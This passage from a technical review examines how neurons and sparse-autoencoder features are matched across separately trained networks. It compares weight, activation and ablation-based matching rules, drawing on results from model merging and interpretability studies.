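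The result depends on several choices in training and evaluation:

- Weight decay was strong, at 0.003. With 0.0001, VGG11 and ResNet20 had large barriers.
- The loss barrier approached zero only after rescaling the merged network's final scores. This rescaling leaves the predicted class unchanged and corrects the network's confidence.
- The convolutional networks needed fresh statistics for batch normalisation, which rescales each channel according to its mean and variance over a batch of images.

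A general tolerance of weight changes does not seem to explain why wide networks merge successfully. To test this explanation, Ito and colleagues moved one network in a random direction by the distance that separated it from the other. Accuracy hardly fell in wide networks, but the hidden activations also hardly changed, whereas those of two separately trained networks differ considerably. Such tolerance would not explain the shrinking output either.

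A low barrier can therefore occur because matching brought the important directions of the two networks together, or because the networks are so nearly perpendicular that they don't interfere. Some of the best-known successes of matching used very wide networks, so a fair test should include random permutations under the same conditions. At standard width, random permutations usually fail, as averaging without matching did for Singh and Jaggi's VGG11 networks, so a successful merge at that width shows that the pairing is much better than a random one.

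Two networks can also merge easily because they share weights. Bürgin and colleagues studied networks with large fixed weights and found that averaging worked without matching. The merge may have succeeded mostly because training had changed so little, so it doesn't show that each feature had settled in the same unit in both networks. They prove that if the trained part of every unit is at most $\beta$ times the size of the fixed part, the difference between the average layer's outputs and the average of the two layers' outputs has an upper bound that shrinks as $\beta^{3/2}$. Making the trained part ten times smaller lowers this bound about 32-fold.

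### Bringing in a third network

Correspondence should be transitive, so if unit 17 of network A and unit 240 of network B both correspond to unit 5 of network C, they should correspond to each other. A stricter test is therefore to match A and B separately to C, then merge A with B using the pairing those matches imply, without matching A and B directly.

Sharma and colleagues give the definitions behind this test. A set of networks has weak linear connectivity if, for every pair A and B, some permutation of B, which may differ for each A, removes the barrier between them. Strong linear connectivity requires one permutation for each network, such that applying them all removes the barrier between every pair. Weak connectivity need not imply strong connectivity, but strong implies weak, because applying B's permutation and then the inverse of A's removes the barrier between B and the original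 A.

In their three-network tests with VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the barrier between A and B fell as the networks became wider, with both weight and activation matching, but it stayed much higher than when A and B were matched directly. They conjecture that very wide networks have strong connectivity. The later result on merging without permutations makes this evidence harder to interpret, because extra width can also lower barriers between badly paired networks. Running the same test with random permutations at each width would separate the two effects.

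Ito and colleagues used the three-network test to compare weight matching with straight-through matching. The table shows the accuracy lost by merging, in percentage points. "Direct" is the mean loss for the two pairs that the method matched, and "indirect" is the loss for the pair linked only through the third network.

| Network and data | Weight matching, direct | Weight matching, indirect | Straight-through, direct | Straight-through, indirect |
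|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 32.0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 14.5 | 34.5 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

On VGG11, straight-through matching gave better direct merges than weight matching but by far the worse indirect merges, which combine networks that the method had never compared. A test with only two networks would therefore have favoured straight-through matching, even though its pairing does not carry over to indirect merges. For ResNet20, the indirect loss barrier was 0.294 with weight matching and 1.693 with straight-through matching. The alignment score for the indirect pairs was also clearly above zero after weight matching.

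Even with weight matching, the indirect merges lost more accuracy than the direct ones. Some loss is expected if the pairings are only mostly right. For example, if each match to C gives 80% of units the correct partner, and the errors are independent, only about 64% of the indirect pairings come from two correct ones.

### Making the pairings consistent

When weight matching is run on each pair of networks separately, following the pairings from A to B to C and back to A does not return units to their starting positions, so the pairings are not cycle-consistent. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024), in *$C^2M^3$*, found a barrier between A and the reordered copy of A that this loop produces, even though both compute exactly the same function.

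Their remedy is to match every network to a shared ordering, which they call the universe. If $P^A$ takes the universe's order to A's order, and $P^B$ does the same for B, the pairing that maps B to A is

$$P^{AB}=P^A(P^B)^{\top}.$$

Around a loop, each permutation meets its own inverse and cancels:

$$P^{AC}P^{CB}P^{BA}=P^A(P^C)^{\top}P^C(P^B)^{\top}P^B(P^A)^{\top}=I.$$

The algorithm searches for all these permutations together, to bring the weights of every pair of networks close. A simpler way to get consistency is to choose one network as the reference and match the others to it. When five ResNet20 networks at four times the usual width were merged this way, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of reference and fell as low as 65%. The algorithm's shared ordering did as well as the best reference.

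Because the method guarantees consistency, only the quality of its merges can count as evidence for its pairings. Merging five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with this method gave 40% test accuracy, compared with 37% for an earlier algorithm by Ainsworth and colleagues that repeatedly matches each network to the average of the others. Requiring consistency evidently allows comparably good merges, though both accuracies are low before further correction.

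A meaningless pairing can easily be consistent. For example, ranking the units in each layer by the total size of their incoming weights and pairing units of equal rank gives perfectly consistent pairings across any number of networks, but the paired units may respond to entirely different inputs. Consistency is therefore evidence for a pairing only if the method did not impose it and the merges also work. Even then, it doesn't show which of two near-duplicate units is the right match, because exchanging them hardly affects a merge.

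### Reasons for a failed merge

A failed merge does not show that the units have no counterparts, because a better permutation may exist, as it did for the partly trained networks that weight matching could not align. The search can also be unreliable. Crisostomi and colleagues matched the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random order in which the usual algorithm visits layers, and the merged accuracy varied by up to 10%.

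Implementation may matter as well. In *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and could not reproduce the zero barrier that Ainsworth and colleagues had reported, despite using a public reimplementation that several people had tested. The algorithm that matches each network to the average of the others did much worse with eight networks than with four. Franke and colleagues point out that this average may be a broken network, and so a poor target. Merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, worked better.

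A merge can also fail when the pairing is good, because of variance collapse. Suppose that two paired units have the same variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2+s^2+2\rho s^2}{4}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,s^2.$$

If two paired units have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them removes a quarter of the variance. If each of ten layers loses a quarter of the variance that reaches it, only about 6% is left at the end, and later layers receive far weaker signals than those they were trained on.

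The remedy in *REPAIR* is to rescale and shift each unit of the merged network until its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two originals:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\frac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2},\qquad s_{\text{new}}=\frac{s_A+s_B}{2}.$$

This correction doesn't change the pairing, but it can greatly improve the merged network's accuracy. When Crisostomi and colleagues merged five VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the merged network had 11% test accuracy, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The correction raised it to 62% with the same permutations. For five merged ResNets, it raised accuracy from 40% to 69%.

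Variance collapse also helps to explain an early disagreement. Singh and Jaggi found a barrier of 16% for a standard ResNet18, while Ainsworth and colleagues reported almost none for some of their networks. According to *REPAIR*, the difference came from layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input and so limits the collapse. With the correction, the ResNet18 barrier fell to 1.5%.

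In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) found the same problem when merging networks fine-tuned for different tasks from two separately pretrained models. Matching helped only moderately, and the merged network's activations differed more from those of the original networks in deeper layers. Correcting the activations' scale and offset for each task improved the merges considerably. Such corrections also make the test easier to pass, so merges that use random permutations for comparison should be corrected too.

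A well-aligned merge can still perform poorly after its normalisation statistics are corrected. Ito and colleagues matched ResNet50 networks by weights on ImageNet and recomputed the normalisation statistics. The alignment score for strong components rose to about 0.5, more than twice the score for VGG11, but the merged network was only 40% accurate, compared with 76% for the originals. Ito and colleagues suggest that inputs to these layers do not concentrate on the strong directions, so aligning those directions does less to preserve the output. They also suggest that wider networks would merge better.

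## Does the choice of method change which neurons and features are reported as shared?

Researchers who merge networks can check a pairing by testing the merged network. Interpretability researchers, who study what individual units and features represent, often have no such test. They choose a similarity score and call a feature shared between two networks if its match scores above a chosen cut-off. Because this definition of "shared" depends on the score, using a different score can change which features are reported as shared.

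Changing the matching rule can alter what fraction of features count as shared, which partner each feature gets, or how training methods rank for reproducibility. These can change separately. If a stricter rule lowers the shared fraction by ten percentage points for every method, the ranking stays the same. If two near-duplicate features exchange partners, neither the fraction nor the ranking changes.

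### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked how many neurons (here, the hidden units of the feedforward layers) reappear when a language model is retrained from another seed. Using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), they recorded the activations of every neuron in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one of them, model a, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

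The medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 neurons, so the best of that many correlations may be fairly high by chance. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons in place of the neurons themselves. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two searches, averaged over the set $M$ of other models:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}-\max_j\bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}\Big).$$

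Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a random mixture. A neuron whose best matches average 0.75 and whose baseline is 0.20 has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called neurons with an excess above 0.5 universal. By this rule, 1,253 neurons (1.3%) in the medium model were universal. The share was the same in Pythia-160M, another language model, but was 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

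They state that no principled threshold exists, so these percentages depend partly on the chosen threshold of 0.5. The choice of comparison model mattered less. For the average neuron, the best correlation was only 0.05 higher in the most favourable model than in the least favourable one.

This is activation matching without the one-to-one condition. Several neurons may have the same partner, and the partner may be in a different layer, although the best matches tended to be at similar depths. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the same correlation and cut-off to 5 million tokens and follows the neurons through training. It labels neurons separately for each comparison model instead of averaging over all of them, so a neuron can be universal with respect to one model and not another.

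Weight matching would have been harder here. A feedforward neuron reads from and writes to a long vector called the residual stream, whose coordinates have no common meaning in models trained from different seeds, so the weights of two neurons are comparable only after those coordinates are matched too. Gurnee and colleagues examined weights only after choosing the universal neurons by activation. These neurons typically had large weights, which fits the finding of Sharma and colleagues that large weights indicate a unit's role better than small ones.

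### Matching features by encoder and by decoder

Comparing weights is much easier for sparse autoencoders. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model take the same activations as input and reconstruct them, so their weights share one set of coordinates. An SAE also has only one hidden layer, so the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing by weights exactly, and a failed search cannot explain why two matchings differ.

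Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this to measure how far features depend on the seed. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different initial weights. They then ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the cosine similarities between encoder rows and once on those between decoder directions. Let $\pi_E(i)$ and $\pi_D(i)$ be the partners that the two matchings give feature $i$. The feature is shared if

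$$\pi_E(i)=\pi_D(i)=j,\qquad \cos(e_i,e'_j)\ge 0.7,\qquad \cos(d_i,d'_j)\ge 0.7,$$

where $e$ stands for encoder rows, $d$ for decoder directions, and the prime marks the second SAE.

Under this rule, 42% of the features were shared. The share was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model. Comparing more seeds reduced the number of features that appeared unique. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

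The cosine similarities for the Pythia SAEs formed a high group and a low group, so a cut-off between them is less arbitrary than it would be if the scores were evenly spread. The average similarity was 0.72 for features that the encoder and decoder matchings paired with the same partner, and 0.33 for features they paired with different partners. The two matchings therefore disagreed mostly on features without a close counterpart in the other SAE.

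The rule combines two matchings, but both compare weights. As with hidden units, two features can respond alike but fail the rule because their encoder rows differ along a direction in which the inputs barely vary. Two features can also pass the rule but respond differently. For example, the encoder rows (0.95, 0.31) and (0.95, −0.31) have a cosine of 0.81, but if the model's activations have variance 0.01 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the weighted sums of the two features have a correlation of −0.83.

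Paulo and Belrose offer some evidence from activations. They had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it. In a pair with similarity 0.97, both descriptions were about adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a pair with similarity 0.44, the model described one feature as abbreviations in legal citations and the other as punctuation marks.

### Looser rules

Several studies from 2026 use a simpler rule, which counts a feature as matched if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in the other SAE. The rule does not use the encoder, and several features can match the same feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

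Requiring matches to be one-to-one seems to make little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to the Hungarian algorithm, which enforces this condition, the new set of matched features overlapped with the original by 97.8%. Paulo and Belrose dropped the condition, matching each feature to its nearest neighbour, and the share of features they counted as shared hardly changed.

Dropping the encoder condition can greatly change which features are reported as shared. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) reported results with and without this condition for the same SAEs. They trained small SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits, some with a penalty on large weights and some without. An L1 penalty grows with the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty with their squares. The table shows the results for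 SAEs in which each decoder direction started equal to its encoder row.

| Weight penalty | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | Strict rule, all features | Strict rule, alive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| L1 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| L2 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

Without a penalty, the loose rule matches almost half of the features and the strict rule matches fewer than 2%. The choice of rule also changes which training method looks best. Features trained with the L2 penalty are less reproducible than those trained with no penalty when measured by decoder cosine, but several times more reproducible by the strict rule. The ranking of L1 and L2 also depends on which features are counted, with L1 slightly ahead when all features count but well behind when only "alive" ones do. Jedryszek and Crook call a feature alive if its encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine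 above 0.1.

The blank pixels at the edges of the digits probably explain part of the gap between the rules. Without a penalty, encoder weights on these pixels keep their random starting values, which differ between seeds. The decoder has to reproduce the blank pixels, so training pushes its weights there towards zero in every run. Decoder directions can therefore agree across seeds while encoder rows still differ, until a penalty shrinks the unused encoder weights. Activation matching would not be affected by those weights and might count many more features as shared than the strict rule does, but Jedryszek and Crook did not try it.

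Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked the loose rule against activations. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds and called a feature stable if it had a decoder match in both other runs. In SAEs that kept the 64 strongest features for each token, 64% of features were stable. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

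This is good evidence that, in these SAEs, a decoder match usually finds a feature that responds to the same tokens. It does not show how many features the rule misses, because Lim and colleagues tested only features that had already passed it. A feature without a close decoder match could still have a partner with similar activations. The seeds also used the same data order, which probably made their features easier to match.

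Figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the matching rules are nearly the same. Like Lim and colleagues, Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Without a weight penalty, fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match, compared with 64% for Lim and colleagues. Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs had twice as many features, and training length also matters. Among the features Lim and colleagues could label as clearly stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

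The meaning of "shared" also depends on the number of seeds. If a feature has a 75% chance of reappearing in each independent run, it has a 56% chance of appearing in both of two other runs and a 94% chance of appearing in at least one.

### When must the encoder and decoder matchings agree?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which the two weight-based matchings must eventually coincide. They compare an SAE trained on a large sample of activations with one trained on a fixed fraction of it. Let $\bar E$ be the matrix of encoder rows, each scaled to length 1 and written as a column. The distance between two SAEs after the best reordering is

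$$d_E(\theta,\theta')=\min_{P}\big\|\bar E(\theta)-\bar E(\theta')P\big\|_F,$$

which is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. The decoder distance $d_D$ has the same form. Their theorem states that both distances shrink to zero as the sample grows, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Both SAEs have the same architecture and training objective.
- The loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole population of activations.
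- Training comes ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- All solutions with the lowest population loss have the same features, apart from their order, and any clearly different set of features has a higher loss.

The encoder and decoder matchings therefore become identical with probability approaching 1 if the best matching is also better than every other by a fixed margin. Two identical features would violate the margin condition, because swapping them would give an equally good matching.

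The fourth assumption is the most important, since it says there is only one right set of features to find. The theorem is therefore most useful as a test of its assumptions, because at least one must be false if features still differ after training on a great deal of data. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which would violate the third assumption. Gerasimov and colleagues find that unstable features span much the same subspaces in every run, which suggests that the fourth may be false.

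With limited data, both matchings can give a feature the same partner even if the two features are not very similar, because a matching assigns the best available partner, however poor. If a feature has a cosine of 0.4 with one candidate and about 0.02 with all the others, both matchings will probably pair it with that candidate, even though their cosine is far below 0.7. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions have cosines close to zero, so even a weak resemblance can stand out.

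Ghosh and colleagues measured this by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. The ReLU SAEs use a penalty to keep activations sparse, while the BatchTopK SAEs keep a fixed average number of active features per token.

| SAE type | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Also both cosines at least 0.7 |
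|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

For BatchTopK, using ten times as much data raised the proportion of strictly shared features from 2% to 29%, while agreement on each feature's partner rose only from 67% to 83%. With the smallest amount of data, treating agreement as evidence that two features are the same would have overstated reproducibility thirtyfold.

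These figures may not carry over to SAEs trained from different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the features have the same index in both SAEs (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. The SAEs probably shared an initialisation, and some of the agreement may be left over from it. One of the pairs with equal indices has an average cosine below 0.2 and quite different descriptions, as one would expect if only a trace of the starting weights linked the two features. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about an earlier comparison between SAEs from adjacent layers, which were all initialised with the same seed.

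The cut-off can also decide which type of SAE looks more reproducible. For Qwen3-8B, another language model, the shares at 50 million tokens were:

| SAE type | Both cosines at least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| BatchTopK | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |

BatchTopK is ahead at cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 but well behind at 0.7. Many of its features are moderately similar to their partners, whereas ReLU has more pairs that are nearly identical. On Pythia-160M, ReLU is ahead at all three cut-offs. A single cut-off would not have shown this difference between the models.

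### The same SAEs matched by decoders and by activations

The comparisons so far mostly vary the matching rule within one family of methods. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, provide the most direct test of weights against activations, because they matched the same trained dictionaries (sets of decoder directions) in both ways. They introduce ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, and compare it with six kinds of SAE.

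Choi and colleagues matched features in two ways between dictionaries of 12,288 features, trained from three seeds on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The first method paired features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The second recorded each feature's average activation on each of 50,000 images, a list they called the feature's footprint, and used the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the most similar footprints.

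Each matching of the features was scored in several ways. The table gives the mean decoder cosine of the paired features and the mean correlation between their activations. "D" marks features paired by decoder, and "F" marks features paired by footprint.

| Method | Decoder cosine, D | Decoder cosine, F | Activation correlation, D | Activation correlation, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.744 | 0.745 |
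| MP-SAE | 0.694 | 0.644 | 0.276 | 0.288 |
| iSAE | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| TopK | 0.558 | 0.525 | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| ReLU | 0.525 | 0.496 | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| BatchTopK | 0.480 | 0.428 | 0.437 | 0.458 |
| Matryoshka | 0.271 | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.199 |

The ranking is the same under both matchings for the activation correlations and for a third score based on footprints. For the decoder cosines, MP-SAE and iSAE swap second and third place, so Choi and colleagues' report that the ranking is identical under both matchings is not quite correct. ConSDL comes first in every column.

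Footprint matching lowered the decoder cosine by 0.01 to 0.08. Some loss was expected, because decoder matching picks pairs to make this score high. The activation correlation is a fairer comparison, though it slightly favours footprint matching because footprints also come from activations. The correlation fell by at most 0.001 and rose by up to 0.021. Footprint matching was therefore about as good as decoder matching at pairing features with similar activations, and a little better for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and MP-SAE.

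The ranking depends far more on the score used to compare paired features than on how they were paired. When features are paired by decoder, MP-SAE, which selects its active features one at a time, ranks second by decoder cosine but sixth by activation correlation. Pairing by footprint instead moves it to third by decoder cosine and leaves it sixth by activation correlation. Its features point in similar directions across runs but are active on different inputs.

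Comparing decoders can give a different result from comparing activations. In one test on artificial data with known true features, the decoder directions of a ReLU SAE had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true activations. When Choi and colleagues kept the decoder and recomputed the activations by optimisation, the correlation rose to 0.98. The SAE had learned the right directions, but its encoder estimated their strengths inaccurately, an error that comparing decoders alone would not have revealed.

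Choi and colleagues do not report how many features changed partner, but their scores imply a rough minimum. If all the cosines are between 0 and 1, a change of partner can lower a feature's cosine by at most 1. Matryoshka's average fell by 0.082, so at least 8% of its features, or about 1,000, must have changed partner. For ConSDL the minimum is about 1%. The true numbers could be much higher, because a feature that resembles nothing in the other dictionary can change partner with almost no drop in its cosine.

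They also do not give the share of features above a fixed cut-off under each matching. That share may well have changed less than the partners did. In the SAEs of Lim and colleagues, features with a close decoder match also had one partner that clearly stood out in activations. In the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, disagreements mostly concerned features with low similarity. If the same is true here, the two matchings differ mainly on features that would not count as shared under either.

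The test covers only one of the 36 combinations of model, dictionary size and sparsity in the paper. It supports the ranking of methods in that setting but provides little evidence about individual pairs.

### A layer where decoders and activations disagree

The two kinds of similarity gave almost completely different results in *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026). The researchers trained SAEs on networks that solve equations for shocks, waves and heat flow. Each SAE had 512 features and took a layer of 128 units as input. For six equations, they compared SAEs from three seeds.

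The features did not reproduce when matched by their decoder vectors. The mean cosine after Hungarian matching was between 0.265 and 0.270, compared with 0.255 for two random dictionaries. If most pairs were at the random level, no more than about 3% could have reached a cosine of 0.7. Yet nearly all the features seemed to reproduce when matched by activation. The correlation between a feature and its best match in another SAE averaged 0.81 to 0.86 over the points in space and time where the network was evaluated. A researcher using the decoder rule would therefore report almost no shared features, while one using an activation rule with a cut-off of 0.5 would probably report that most were shared.

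Patil and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer's activity, which occupies only a few effective dimensions (between 2.7 and 5.5 by their measure). As a result, many different sets of decoder directions can produce the same activations. They conclude that the features' behaviour is reproducible and that researchers should interpret features through their activations.

The high correlations may be weaker evidence of shared features than they appear, however. In a space of four dimensions, the nearest of 512 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.98 with any given direction. Feature activations are not simple projections, so this figure does not apply directly, but it shows that a large dictionary in a small space will contain close matches by chance. Patil and colleagues compare the decoder cosines with random dictionaries but give no such baseline for the correlations.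 In this layer, the decoder score may be low for features that do have counterparts, and the activation score may be high for features that have none. Gurnee and colleagues' random mixtures would be one way to test whether the correlations are higher than chance.

### Do papers disclose the rule and test others?

The papers discussed here generally state their matching rule, some in detail. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) specifies that several features may match the same target, that the cosine keeps its sign, and that averages cover only alive features. The sign matters because absolute values, which Jedryszek and Crook use, would let two features match even if they push the model's activations in opposite directions.

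Alternative rules have been tested less evenly across studies. The table lists each study's main rule for matching SAE features and the alternatives compared with it.

| Study | Main rule | Alternatives compared |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one, 0.7 | Other cut-offs, nearest neighbour |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Decoder, nearest neighbour, 0.7 | Other cut-offs, one-to-one matching |
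| Lim and colleagues | Decoder, nearest neighbour, 0.7 | Cut-offs set by chance level, activations of matched pairs |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one, 0.7 | Decoder alone, nearest neighbour |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one, 0.7 | Cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Choi and colleagues | Decoder, one-to-one, mean score | One-to-one matching by activations |
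| Patil and colleagues | Decoder, one-to-one, mean score | Activation correlation, nearest neighbour |

Most of the alternatives still compare weights but change the cut-off or the one-to-one condition. Only Choi and colleagues built a complete one-to-one matching from activations. The common cut-off of 0.7 makes the studies look more alike than they are, because some apply it to the decoder alone and others to both the decoder and the encoder.

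A fixed cut-off can also be too strict for some SAEs. Lim and colleagues replaced the 0.7 cut-off with a value based on the similarities that arise by chance in each dictionary. For SAEs with 256 active features per token, this raised the matched share from 1–4% to 13–15%, but they still had far fewer matches than SAEs with 64 or 128 active features.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output, alongside the number of close decoder matches. Counting the features whose partners change with the matching method would take less work to add. Choi and colleagues have released their code and trained weights, so other researchers could rebuild both matchings and make this count separately for features above and below the 0.7 cut-off.

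## Do matched features do the same thing when removed?

A third way to judge a match is to remove a feature from the model, separately remove its partner in another SAE, and compare how the model's output changes. Removing a feature, also called ablation, means subtracting what it adds to a layer's activations on each input and running the later layers on the result. Ablation tests what the model does with a feature, which the feature's weights and activations don't show directly.

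Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) define separate measures of decoder similarity, activation similarity and effect similarity in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* They prove that the first two can disagree completely. For example, two features can add exactly the same direction to the layer but never be active together, if one is active when some signal is at most 2 and the other when it exceeds 2.

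The similarity of effects depends on both, and also on the later layers. If those layers multiply their input by a fixed matrix $J$, the similarity of two features' effects is

$$\rho\,\cos(Jd,\,Jd'),$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations over all inputs, and $d$ and $d'$ are their decoder directions. Suppose that these directions are proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which gives them a cosine of 0.98. If the later layers ignore the first coordinate, removing one feature pushes the output in exactly the opposite direction to removing the other. The later layers of a real network are nonlinear, so the formula holds only approximately there.

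Weights can still predict some effects of removing a feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied two language models and picked features with weights that linked them to a small group of related words. Removing such a feature changed the model's score for its top word more than removing a comparable feature without such a link in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. They removed one feature at a time and did not compare features across seeds.

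### The output test

Karl Li made that comparison in November 2026, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector over twelve layers. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and paired every sampled feature with its partner in each of the other four SAEs, for a total of 2,560 pairs per setting. Li matched the features one-to-one, using only the decoder half of Paulo and Belrose's procedure.

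Let $\delta$ be the change in the encoder's output when Li removes the first feature, and $\delta'$ the change when Li removes its partner. The output error is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

with both sums taken over the same 500 photographs, none of which Li used to train the SAEs. If removing the partner has no effect, the error is 1. If it has the same effect at half the size, the error is 0.25, which is the largest error that Li accepts as a pass.

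| Setting | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 512 | 304 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% | 89% |

Every pair that passed the removal test had both cosines above 0.7, so the strict weight-based rule missed none of them. But the rule also accepted many pairs that failed the test. At DINOv2 layer 6, two in five of the 512 accepted pairs failed. A study that reported all 512 as shared features because their weights match would be wrong about the effect of removing many of them.

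The shares depend on the chosen tolerance of 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.1, they fall to 7.5%, 34% and 61%, and with 0.5 they rise to 16%, 46% and 75%. The order of the settings stays the same.

The share of pairs that pass the test depends heavily on the layer and the dictionary size. Li designed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Switching to layer 6 lowered the share to 12%, while halving the number of features instead raised it to 70%. The later layers are probably not the main reason for the low share at layer 6, because far fewer pairs at that layer had similar weights.

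The choice of photographs mattered less. With 500 new photographs, the numbers of pairs that passed were 316, 1,045 and 1,783, close to the original counts. All the photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so the result might differ on medical scans or satellite images.

Li also ran three controls to find out how often unrelated features pass:

- **Random directions.** The second SAE kept its random initial decoder directions and trained only its encoder. None of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.
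- **Artificial data.** The second SAE trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. One pair of 2,560 passed in one setting and none in another. (Li did not run this control at DINOv2 layer 6.)
- **Exchanged partners.** Both SAEs were ordinary, but each feature received the partner of another feature. None of 4,608 pairs passed.

Chance therefore explains almost none of the passes. But the controls are weak, because a randomly chosen partner usually has nothing in common with the feature. Using each feature's second-best partner as the control would be a harder test of whether the best one is special.

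Features that fail to reappear may also matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues masked two groups of features in GPT-2: those that reappear in nearly every run and those that reappear in almost none. Masking the reproducible features damaged next-word predictions much more, even when they masked four times as many of the rarely reappearing features to make up for how rarely those are active.

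### What has to agree at the edited layer

The output test requires running all the later layers for every feature. A cheaper comparison stops at the layer where the edit takes place. On each patch, the first feature adds its activation $z$ times its direction $d$, and its partner adds $z'd'$. Both directions have length 1, so

$$\frac{\sum\|z'd'-zd\|^2}{\sum\|zd\|^2}=\frac{\sum z'^2+\sum z^2-2\,(d\cdot d')\sum zz'}{\sum z^2}=1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

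Here $c=d\cdot d'$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations, and $r$ is the ratio of the partner's overall activation strength to the first feature's. Li calls this quantity the layer error and applies the same limit of 0.25.

| Decoder cosine $c$ | Activation cosine $\rho$ | Strength ratio $r$ | Layer error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 | pass |
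| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 | fail |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | fail |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | pass |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | fail |

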